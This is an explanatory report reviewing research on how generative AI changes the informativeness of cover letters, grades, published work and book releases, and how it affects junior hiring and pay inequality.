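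Employers had good reason to change their minds about cover letters. Among workers they hired before ChatGPT, those whose letters were one standard deviation better were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, the quality of the letter didn't predict ratings at all. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted ratings, but employers can't see that time. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

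The letters lost information even though the standard deviation of their scores rose from about 3.0 to 4.6 on an 18-point scale, as in the case where AI adds noise. The spread probably grew because workers used AI to very different degrees. Among people with access to the website's tool, nearly half used it for less than a tenth of their applications, and about a quarter used it for more than nine-tenths.

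This comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as the rise in the average number of applications per job from 29 to 63. But the timing suggests that AI played a part. The link between letters and hiring was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out, then began to weaken, and weakened further after the website introduced its tool in April 2023.

### What if letters revealed nothing?

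None of those results measures ability directly. To estimate what the loss of letters would mean for able workers, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market, assuming, as in Spence's theory, that effort is less of a burden for able workers. For each application, they inferred the level of ability at which the worker's bid and time spent would make sense. The letters' scores had a correlation of 0.55 with this inferred ability and so accounted for about 30% of its variation. Reputation, country and time of arrival together accounted for only about 3%.

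The researchers then simulated the same market without informative letters, leaving employers to choose by price and those other details. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%. Able workers tended to need higher pay to accept a job, so they lost out when price mattered more. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower pay made up for hiring weaker workers. The total benefit to employers and workers fell by about 1%.

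These results come from a simulation of an extreme case. In the real market, a better letter still helped in 2024, though less than before. The simulation also leaves out any effect of AI on the work, which could make a less able programmer more useful to an employer. And the 19% and 14% figures rely on inferring ability from time spent on an application, a method that would class a patient but mediocre programmer as able.

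### A tool that writes the letter

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at Freelancer.com's tool. With one click, it writes a letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Only people on the more expensive membership plans could use it at first, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers analysed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured how tailored each letter was by how closely its distinctive words matched those in the job post.

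Cui and colleagues compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 SD on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31 SD. Access helped weaker writers more; a worker whose earlier letters were one SD more tailored than average gained only about half as much from it as the average worker.

As this gap narrowed, employers paid less attention to tailoring. The link between tailoring and callbacks (when an employer contacts an applicant for a private chat) weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 51% among employers who had recently hired on the website and by 28.5% among the others. Perhaps experienced employers noticed sooner that the letters had changed.

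People who didn't use the tool also lost some of the reward for tailoring their letters. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for letters written without the tool and by 70% for letters written with it. Some of the people who didn't use it may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't tell for certain who had written every word themselves.

Comparing workers with and without access to the tool shows how it changed their letters. The fall in the value of tailoring is weaker evidence of the tool's effect, because it comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks earlier. But it makes little difference to an employer trying to find an able worker which AI wrote the letters.

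AI-written letters may still contain a little information about applicants. People sent more than three-quarters of them within a minute of clicking the button, but those who had written more tailored letters before the launch spent longer editing. When the same worker spent longer editing one AI draft than another, the application with the longer edit was more likely to lead to an offer. But people may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not have caused the offer.

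### Better letters, but more interviews?

Freelance coding jobs last hours or days, but companies hire graduates for years, so a letter matters differently to them. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues therefore worked with four large companies in the Netherlands: Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. In spring 2024, 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities had about an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at one of them. A randomly chosen group received a ten-minute guide to writing prompts and could then use ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Two recruiters from the company, who did not know there were two groups, graded each application and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to invite the applicant to an interview.

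Letters written with access to ChatGPT scored 0.22 SD higher on average, although the evidence for this gain is fairly weak. The difference was largest among the weakest letters, at 0.32 SD at the 10th percentile. Yet recruiters were not clearly more willing to interview the applicants. Their interview decisions depended most on the motivation paragraphs and on layout and clarity, and ChatGPT made no clear difference to either. It mainly improved introductions and closing paragraphs, even though nearly three-quarters of the students had asked it for help with the content of their motivation section. It also cut grammatical mistakes by more than a third but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

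The result for interviews is imprecise. ChatGPT may have made no difference, but the data are also consistent with it doubling the odds that a recruiter gave a higher rating. The experiment also doesn't directly show masking. Abbas Nejad and colleagues measured applicants' ability by the grade on the letter itself, and inferred from the narrower gap in grades that letters had become less informative. The simple model shows that this follows only if the noise didn't shrink too. Their estimate that AI could reduce the efficiency of matching people to jobs by up to 0.8% depends on the same inference.

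In a second experiment, researchers hired 401 recruiters online, most of them in the United Kingdom, to grade five of the students' letters each. Some recruiters learned only that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters and had to guess which. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Others learned which letters it had helped with. They didn't mark those letters down, but they gave higher grades to strong letters written without AI than the guessing recruiters did. That comparison is based on only two strong letters, so the difference may not hold for strong letters in general.

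If it does hold generally, able writers would benefit from a rule requiring applicants to disclose AI use, which about half of the recruiters favoured. But applicants who used AI would have a reason to hide it, and recruiters couldn't detect it by reading. Employers on Freelancer.com may be slightly better at detecting it, since they discounted letters written with the website's tool about twice as much as other letters. They often see dozens of letters for one job, many written with the same tool, and may notice the similarities.

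### What do employers use instead?

On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on reputation after the tool's launch. The link between callbacks and workers' scores from past reviews grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in bids, pay or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. Employers seem to have found a reasonable substitute for what they used to learn from letters. But the data cover only the first five months after the launch, and a job can be completed without being done well.

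Few other employers have such a record to consult. Kessler suggests using recommendations, and describes a trial, conducted with Sara Heller, in which a random group of young workers got a short letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. The letter raised their employment over the next year by 4.5% and their earnings over four years by 4.9%. AI could write such a letter too, but a former employer still has to endorse it. To show interest, Kessler recommends that applicants spend time in ways AI can't imitate, such as meeting a current employee for coffee or offering to attend an interview in person.

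In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests live interviews and tests for more valuable jobs. An employer could also hire someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. A supervised test is the most direct way to measure unassisted ability, but it takes time, so somebody who wants a $100 website can't test 60 applicants.

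AI may make interviews cheaper. Bloomberg Law's *Study Adds Nuance to AI Investment Debate* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 67,000 job seekers to an interview with an AI voice agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between them. The results favoured the AI agent. Using AI to assess the letters looks less promising, because when Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade the students' letters, it gave higher marks to those it had helped to write.

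Employers also have to decide which abilities they want to measure. If a job allows AI, a test without it measures only part of what matters, because the people who do best without AI are not always the best with it. An employer could set one task with AI and another without it, both taken from the job.

### Who loses when the record counts for more?

Workers without a track record have the most to lose from this shift. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, employers would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for a newcomer of the same ability. A newcomer could make up part of that difference with an excellent cover letter. Now newcomers need reviews to get hired, but they can't earn any until someone hires them.

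Removing letters from the simulation shifted hiring much less between groups with different reputations than between workers of different ability. This suggests that able newcomers would lose out because employers could no longer tell them from the others, but that newcomers as a whole would not lose much. The simulation may understate the harm to newcomers, since its employers didn't start to value a good reputation more, whereas real employers seem to have done so.

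So far, the harm to able newcomers is a prediction. Employers on Freelancer.com still looked at newcomers after ChatGPT's release. People with no previous job there sent 13% of applications before the release and 21% afterwards, and their share of the applications that employers appear to have considered rose from 8% to 15%. These figures don't show whether able newcomers found it harder to get hired.

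Cui and colleagues warn that losing cover letters as a signal could do more damage in markets for first jobs, where employers have fewer other ways to judge applicants. Many school leavers and graduates have no reviews and no former boss to recommend them, and their grades may also be becoming less informative. Referrals favour people who already know somebody at the company. Short trial contracts and supervised tests would be fairer to newcomers because neither requires a work history.

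### Were letters a good measure anyway?

Employers may not have lost much, because cover letters were never a very good measure of ability. Before ChatGPT, half of the applicants on Freelancer.com spent less than about 40 seconds reading the job post and writing their letter. Even before the tool existed, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in who got a callback, after Cui and colleagues accounted for other details of the application. This is partly because callbacks are rare and hard to predict from anything. A letter that was one standard deviation more tailored was still associated with a 17% higher chance of getting the job, and even a weak clue can help an employer choose among 50 applicants.

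Letters can also be unfair because they reward people who write well, even for jobs that require little writing. In the simple model, an applicant's command of English is part of the noise if it has nothing to do with the job. If it accounts for three-quarters of the noise variance and AI removes that part, the share of variation in letters that reflects ability rises from 50% to 80%. If AI also halved k, letters would still be as informative as they were without AI.

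In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, ChatGPT made evaluators less accurate about applicants overall, but more accurate about those from countries where English isn't the main language. Cui and colleagues cite a trial by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton of an older kind of writing assistant, which suggested corrections to text that job seekers had written themselves. It helped them find work without making employers less satisfied. Only about a fifth of those job seekers came from English-speaking countries. A tool that corrects mistakes can remove errors that obscure an applicant's ability while leaving the applicant to supply the content, whereas ChatGPT can also write the content.

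On Freelancer.com, however, employers seem to have valued applications tailored to the job more than good English. Before ChatGPT, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant about as much as bidding $27 less. The same improvement in general quality, which included clear English, was worth about $7. AI therefore removed a fairly small penalty for writing badly, along with much of a larger reward for reading the job post carefully. An able programmer with poor English and good reviews may be better off as a result. One with no reviews also escapes the penalty, but can no longer rely as much on careful tailoring, one of the few ways to stand out.

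## Do grades and published work still show ability?

Homework and take-home exams have probably become a poor guide to what some students can do alone. Whole-course grades, which usually include supervised exams, have changed much less. Scientific papers with more complex writing used to tend to be better, but among papers written with AI, they tend to be worse. Many more new books are being published and the average one has fewer readers, though mostly because of who is writing them.

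### Grades across whole universities

Three large studies compared courses in which AI could do much of the graded work with courses in which it couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, examined 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. The more writing and coding a course required, the more its share of A grades rose after ChatGPT. The share rose an estimated 13 percentage points more in a course with only such tasks than in a course with none. Writing and coding made up about a quarter of the tasks in the average course, so the typical effect is nearer three points.

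Almost all of this rise came from courses in which homework counted for more than 30% of the grade. If students had been learning more, grades should also have risen where exams counted most, so Chirikov concludes that AI was doing the homework. Grades within writing and coding courses also became less spread out, but they did so at least as much where homework counted for little, so AI-written homework doesn't explain this narrowing well.

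*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) covers about 37,000 students at an Israeli university and compares the same students' grades in courses with a lot of at-home work and courses with almost none. After ChatGPT, grades in the courses with a lot of at-home work rose by about one point out of 100 relative to the others. Lower-performing students gained the most, and the probability of failing fell by 30%. Students' rankings also became less consistent, which is a more direct sign that grades were masking differences in ability than a smaller spread in grades would be. However, in a comparison of only closely matched courses, the gain shrank to little more than half a point, and by the second year chance could explain it.

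Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found even less change among 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest. On a four-point scale, grades rose 0.01 to 0.07 points more in courses that relied entirely on unsupervised work than in courses that had none. The estimate depends on how long the pandemic is assumed to have affected grading. Students with weak earlier records gained about as much as those with strong ones.

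They also tested whether grades still sorted students in the same way. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher than a classmate on the SAT entrance test earned grades about 0.21 points higher. After ChatGPT's release, this link did not weaken detectably more in courses with more unsupervised work, and the data rule out an extra weakening of more than about a sixth.

That result is reassuring but doesn't exclude masking. It measures only how steeply grades rise with test scores, and AI could leave that slope unchanged while making grades vary more among students with the same score. The study's archive of course outlines also lacked computer science and business administration, where AI can do much of the homework.

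Zumel Dumlao and colleagues calculate that the three studies' estimates are mostly compatible when put on the same scale. The researchers disagree more about whether such small changes make grades a worse signal of ability.

### Coursework against supervised exams

A course grade can still show ability even if one part of it no longer does. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compared homework with supervised exams in 11 mathematics classes at a Chinese university in 2025. The last two columns show how well homework and the midterm predicted students' ranking in the final exam.

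| Course | Average homework score | Average final exam score | Correlation, homework and final | Correlation, midterm and final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business calculus (2 classes) | 97 to 99 | 73 to 76 | 0.41 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Linear algebra, spring (4) | 94 to 100 | 58 to 79 | −0.18 to 0.52 | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Linear algebra, autumn (3) | 91 to 100 | 49 to 51 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.58 |
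| Calculus III (2) | 97 to 99 | 53 to 57 | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

In nine of the 11 classes, the midterm predicted the final better than homework did. Homework can hardly rank students when nearly all of them score close to 100. But Wang and colleagues have no figures from before ChatGPT, and homework scores may have been just as high then, since students could already help each other or look things up.

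*Argus* (2026) scored students' homework for signs of AI use and compared those scores with exam results over time. In spring 2020 the correlation was slightly positive (0.16). By spring 2026 it was about −0.5 for the two midterms and −0.3 for the final, so students whose homework showed more signs of AI use tended to do worse in exams. AI use may have hurt their learning, or weaker students may have used it more. Either way, a good mark on such homework would overstate what the student knew.

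The most extreme example comes from Brown University, where the economist Roberto Serrano gave a take-home midterm in spring 2026 and, after suspiciously high scores, a supervised final. Among the 59 students who finished the course, the average fell from 95.7 to 48.8. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.06 between the two scores, compared with 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised scores in a study of about 2,000 students before ChatGPT.

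Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which the final was harder, students were more anxious, or high scores fell back towards the average. These classes almost never looked like Serrano's as long as both exams measured the same students' proficiency. Widespread use of AI on the midterm would explain the result, but so would a final that tested largely different material. The scores can't show which of these happened, or that any particular student cheated.

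Changing the format of an exam can change grades for reasons unrelated to AI. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers 1,066 grades from a compulsory management course in Norway, which replaced its take-home exam with a supervised, closed-book one in 2025. Failures rose sharply and middling grades became rarer, while the share of top grades barely changed. Much of this change may come from the loss of books, notes and time, because grades had been broadly similar in all four take-home years, including 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The pattern would also fit the loss of AI help that had mainly benefited weaker students.

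### Can markers or software spot AI text?

The Norwegian paper cites experimental evidence that markers generally can't distinguish students' own work from work that AI has written or altered, which makes it hard to allow for AI use when grading. In a Coursera survey reported by FE News (2025), only about a quarter of university educators were confident they could detect AI text, down from 42% a year earlier.

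Detection software used to be poor too. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 test in which 14 detectors were less than 80% accurate overall. In another, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The best tools are now far better at classifying text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models now match specialised detectors, with almost no false alarms among 9,687 human-written documents.

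Writing that mixes human and AI text is harder to judge. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both commercial detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors very rarely labelled an essay "AI". When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, its false alarms became about ten times as common.

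Small error rates also add up. If a detector wrongly flags one in 200 honest essays, and its errors are independent, about 18% of honest students would be wrongly flagged at least once over 40 essays.

Even a perfect AI detector would identify only where the text came from. One student might understand a subject thoroughly and use AI to tidy the English, while another adds a few sentences to an AI-generated essay they couldn't have written. Both essays mix human and AI writing, even though the students differ greatly in ability.

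### Scientific papers

Journal editors and peer reviewers also judge finished work without seeing how it was made. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The study used the wording of each abstract to estimate whether AI had helped write it, then compared researchers who started using AI with similar ones who hadn't.

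After adopting AI, researchers posted 36% more papers in an archive dominated by physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more in one for biology, and 60% more in one for social science and law. The increase ranged from 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for those with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries. This difference fits the idea that AI helps most when researchers find it hard to write in English.

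Kusumegi and colleagues then looked at whether complex writing, with long words and sentences, still went with better research. They judged quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

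An editor who knows which papers involved AI can still use the reversed link, by treating very elaborate prose as a warning. If the editor doesn't know, the two kinds of paper are mixed together and their patterns partly cancel out. The reversal may also be partly due to how the researchers detected AI, because authors who edit its text carefully are more likely to escape detection and may also do more careful research. The study is observational and covers only AI models available by mid-2024.

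Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, much as employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to past reviews. That would work against researchers who had used AI to improve their English. But more polished writing doesn't always earn higher grades. *Positive & Polished*, a University of Warwick analysis of almost 5,000 student reports over ten years, found that the writing became more formal and sophisticated after 2022 while grades stayed stable. Markers may have given little credit for style, or come to expect more of it.

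### New books

Monthly releases of e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that the average new book sold worse, received fewer ratings and had lower star ratings. More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated text, and these were less widely read than the others.

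The average can fall even if nobody's books get worse. If 100 books have 50 readers each and 200 new ones appear with 10 readers each, the average falls from 50 to about 23, although no book has lost a reader. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that most of the difference in readership between AI and other books comes from who wrote them rather than the AI itself. People whose books would have attracted fewer readers anyway seem to have released more of the AI books.

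Authors who were active before language models spread have released more books, and their output without AI has stayed stable. An earlier version of the study, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, concluded that AI had not displaced them. Newcomers can now produce a book far more easily, but they must compete for attention with many more releases, and established authors already have readers.

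These results suggest that AI has not made authors indistinguishable, since readers still choose some books much more often than others. But readership also reflects publicity, genre and luck. It builds up after publication, so it can't help a reader or publisher judge an unknown author's first book.

### What should a test measure?

Many universities are returning to supervised exams. Topaz and Bahl note that Princeton scheduled 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later. Some teachers instead let students use AI for an assignment and then check whether they understand it.

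*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a programming course in which an AI examiner questioned each student for 16 minutes about code they had submitted. The scores were unrelated to the quality of the code but tracked how well students had done across their degree. In this course, a student's explanation was therefore more informative about the student than the code was. The researchers have not yet compared the system with human examiners. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), students in an introductory course could use AI but had to discuss their code in interviews. Their exam scores were not clearly different from those of earlier classes.

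Records of how students worked are easier to collect but are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps between homework and exams whether students wrote out their working by hand or entered answers online, probably because students could copy the AI's steps. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about computing courses, describes assignments that begin with a statement of how the student used AI, but these statements help only if students are honest.

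Timing can reveal AI use in a large group. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on problems that AI could easily solve in unsupervised mathematics tests fell 11.6% relative to the time they spent on problems involving graphs. There was no such change in supervised tests. But a quick answer doesn't prove that a particular student used AI, because some students work quickly without it.

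Some teachers set tests that allow AI. One course in the workshop report assigned more programming than students could finish on their own, expecting them to use AI. Such tests can still reward knowledge. In *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*, graduate students could use AI in one of two midterms, and access was associated with higher scores only when they had prepared adequately.

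Teachers who favour unassisted tests want a grade to certify what a graduate can do independently. Their critics reply that graduates will use AI at work, so a test that bans it measures performance in an artificial situation. Each side is right about a different use of grades. People's rankings with and without AI only partly match, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

An unassisted test is the better choice when people will have to act without AI, check its answers, or build on what they have learned. A student about to start Calculus III needs to know the earlier calculus, even if an AI can do it well. A supervised exam can exclude AI but still allow books and notes, so that it doesn't also test memory.

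An assisted test makes more sense when the finished work is what matters and AI will be available on the job. Everyone should have the same tool, or the test will partly measure who can pay for a better one. The task must also be hard enough that an unedited AI answer doesn't earn top marks, or the scores will be too close together to rank students. Teachers can check this by mixing unedited AI answers in with the students' work, as Noy and Zhang did in their writing experiment.

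Where ability with AI and ability without it both matter, universities could report two grades. A student who scores 90 on coursework with AI and 50 in a supervised exam has the same average as one who scores 70 on both, but an employer choosing someone to check an AI's work would want to tell the two students apart.

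## Does a smaller performance gap lead to a smaller pay gap?

A smaller performance gap does not necessarily lead to a smaller pay gap, and there is little sign so far that it has. Pay depends on how well people perform, but also on which tasks they do, how many others can do those tasks, and whether companies still hire for them. In the United States, young people's employment has fallen behind in the occupations where AI can do the most, though researchers disagree about how much of this AI caused. Most measurements of pay show little change, and some forecasts predict more inequality while others predict less.

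### From one task to a whole job

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the Harvard economist Lichtinger accepts that AI helps weaker workers more when everyone does the same task. But people who are paid differently usually do different tasks. A junior lawyer drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and plans legal strategy. If AI makes the junior's memos as good as the partner's, a test of memo writing would show the performance gap closing. But the firm pays the partner mainly for other work, so it has no reason to pay the two more equally.

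Occupations also differ in how much AI can help. Suppose one financial analyst earns $30 an hour, a better one earns $50, and a cleaner earns $15. If AI raises the analysts' output enough that they earn $45 and $55, and the cleaner's pay stays the same, the gap between the analysts halves. But the gap between the average analyst and the cleaner grows from $25 to $35.

Lichtinger also objects that a trial that gives workers a tool can't detect a company's decision not to hire. If a company needs fewer support workers because each one is more productive, the people it would have hired never enter the trial. Pay may become more equal among those who have jobs while the people who weren't hired earn nothing.

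### Who uses AI at work?

In trials, researchers also decide who gets AI, whereas in ordinary jobs this depends on employers and workers. About three in ten American workers used AI at work at least weekly in 2026. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports 28%, from a study by Gallup and two other organisations, and a survey for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) found a similar share.

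AI use differs a lot by education, pay and type of job. In a survey by the advocacy group Groundwork and the polling company Ipsos, 80% of college graduates used AI at work at least occasionally, while half of those who had no degree and earned less than $50,000 never used it. Among white-collar workers, 54% used it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers.

A gap in use this large could cancel out a narrowing effect among users. If 80% of a higher-output group and 50% of a lower-output group use AI, users in the lower-output group must gain 1.6 times as much, in percentage terms, for the two groups' average output to grow equally fast. If they gain less, the relative gap between the groups widens.

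These surveys don't show that AI raised anyone's pay. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users are more likely to already hold good jobs. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) cites an earlier study of Danish workers in which those who took up ChatGPT had been earning more before it existed, but workers were slightly less likely to use it with each extra year of experience. Better-paid people may therefore be more likely to use AI overall, even if newcomers are more likely to use it than their experienced colleagues.

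Employers can probably change who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024, including teachers, office clerks and software developers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily. These figures adjust for occupation, age, gender and experience, but employers may offer more support where staff are already keen to use them.

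According to Imas, if tools get cheaper and more employers offer training, the workers who gain most in experiments may start to use AI as much as others do, but otherwise people who started early may keep extending their lead.

### Are companies hiring fewer juniors?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most recent evidence on hiring, drawn from payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, or how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs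 (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall. Young workers didn't leave exposed jobs more often than before, so their shortfall came mainly from slower hiring. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

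Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at replacing knowledge that people learn at college, in which case comparing occupations this way removes part of AI's effect.

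The payroll sample also shows a much larger change than national data. In the payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth by about 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was about 2 points, which chance could explain. Large companies make up a greater share of the payroll sample than of the economy, so 19% may be too high for the country.

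*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms that adopted AI with those that did not, using the online résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. In the May 2026 version, adopters' junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from early 2023. As in the payroll data, this was mainly because of slower hiring. Senior employment stayed on its earlier trend.

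Their theory explains how AI can help juniors most on each task and still reduce demand for them. Suppose a law firm needs 100 memos a month and each junior can write ten, so it employs ten juniors. AI then writes 20 of the memos and lets each junior write twice as many as before, so four juniors can write the other 80. The firm will need more than four only if it wants more memos or gives juniors some of the seniors' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks suited to AI became less common in adverts for junior roles at adopting firms after 2023. They found little sign in the adverts that juniors were taking over senior tasks.

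Evidence from Denmark makes it harder to blame AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen there too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest differences. If chatbots were replacing early-career workers where people used them, employment should have fallen faster at the workplaces that encouraged them.

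The two studies of firms may disagree because they define adoption differently. About 43% of the Danish employers encouraged chatbots, which costs little. Fewer than 4% of the American firms had advertised for the kind of AI specialist Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for, and these firms may have been planning to automate whole tasks. But these firms were also much larger than average and may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested several of these reasons, including higher interest rates, and found that they didn't explain the fall.

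A second possibility is that companies cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do. The American decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, which seems too soon for AI to have taken over much work. If companies hold back for this reason whether or not they use AI, comparing users with non-users would show no effect, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge. Hiring could then recover if AI turned out to be less capable than companies expected, but that seems less likely for the tasks language models do best, because the models have improved greatly since 2023.

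These studies show that fewer people may be getting the chance to start a career in some occupations. But young or junior workers aren't necessarily less skilled, so the studies don't show whether the weakest applicants lost out most. That depends partly on how well employers can still tell stronger applicants from weaker ones.

### When a job becomes easier to do

AI can also change pay by changing who is able to do a job. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that expertise makes people more productive but also protects their pay by keeping out competitors who lack it. A tool that supplies expertise can therefore raise the output of everyone in an occupation while lowering their pay.

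A hypothetical lawyer drafts ten standard contracts a week for $300 each and earns $3,000. AI doubles the lawyer's output to twenty contracts a week. If only lawyers can draft contracts, the larger supply might lower the price to $200, and the lawyer would earn $4,000. But if AI also enables paralegals to draft them, the price might fall to $120, and the lawyer would earn $2,400, a fifth less than before. The pay gap would narrow both because paralegals gained better work and because the lawyer lost income.

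If AI instead takes over only the simplest parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it. The occupation may then employ fewer people but pay them more.

Some evidence supports this distinction. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries. The study found that after ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation increased the expertise a job required, but not where automation reduced it.

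Chatbots may also help people change occupation. In Denmark, chatbot users and non-users moved into new occupations at similar rates before ChatGPT's release, but users were more likely to do so afterwards. The difference was clearest in IT support, where newcomers need no formal qualification and can often choose their own tools. It did not appear in teaching or accountancy, which require years of study.

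The earnings of chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. People often change occupation for better pay, with or without a chatbot, so this difference doesn't measure AI's effect on their earnings. Some may also have started using a chatbot because they had just moved into an unfamiliar job. Humlum and Vestergaard found that these switchers were too few to affect the average earnings of chatbot users.

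### Why forecasts of inequality disagree

Economists have built models of the whole labour market to estimate how these effects combine. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the change in an occupation's pay is roughly

change in pay = effect of higher productivity − effect of more people being able to do the job

To estimate both effects, they had language models rate how much time AI saves on 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, and how much expertise each task requires with and without AI. The table shows the model's predictions for different occupations.

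| Occupations | Productivity gain | New competition | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-paid | Small | Little, and some workers leave for better jobs | Rises a little |
| Upper-middle | Large | Strong | New competition limits the rise |
| Highest-paid | Very large | Little | Rises sharply |

The highest-paid occupations face little new competition because few people are close to qualifying for them, even with AI's help. In this model, higher productivity widens pay gaps between occupations more than easier entry narrows them, so inequality rises overall.

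This result depends on the assumption that AI saves the most time in occupations that require the most expertise. It also depends on language models' ratings of how much easier AI makes each task, and those ratings are hard to check. The model leaves out new tasks that AI might create and doesn't predict how quickly people will adopt AI.

Easier entry would also take time to affect pay. In a second version that includes the cost of retraining, easier entry alone reduces inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run. About four-fifths of that reduction happens within nine years.

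Althoff and Reichardt (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. In their model, workers have several kinds of skill, choose their occupations and learn on the job. AI can help with a task, take it over or simplify it so that it requires less skill. Under these assumptions, AI lowers pay inequality and raises average pay, whether it progresses slowly or quickly.

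This result depends mainly on simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they couldn't do before. Learning to use AI costs these workers more than others, which reduces the fall in inequality but doesn't prevent it. Both teams therefore agree that easier entry makes pay more equal, but they disagree about whether it outweighs AI's other effects. The experiments on single tasks can't settle that because they don't show how many people could change occupations.

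### Could the gains go to owners instead?

More equal pay might not mean more equal incomes, because people also earn money from what they own. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* argues that as AI automates more work, a larger share of income could go to people who own capital, such as stocks, and a smaller share to workers.

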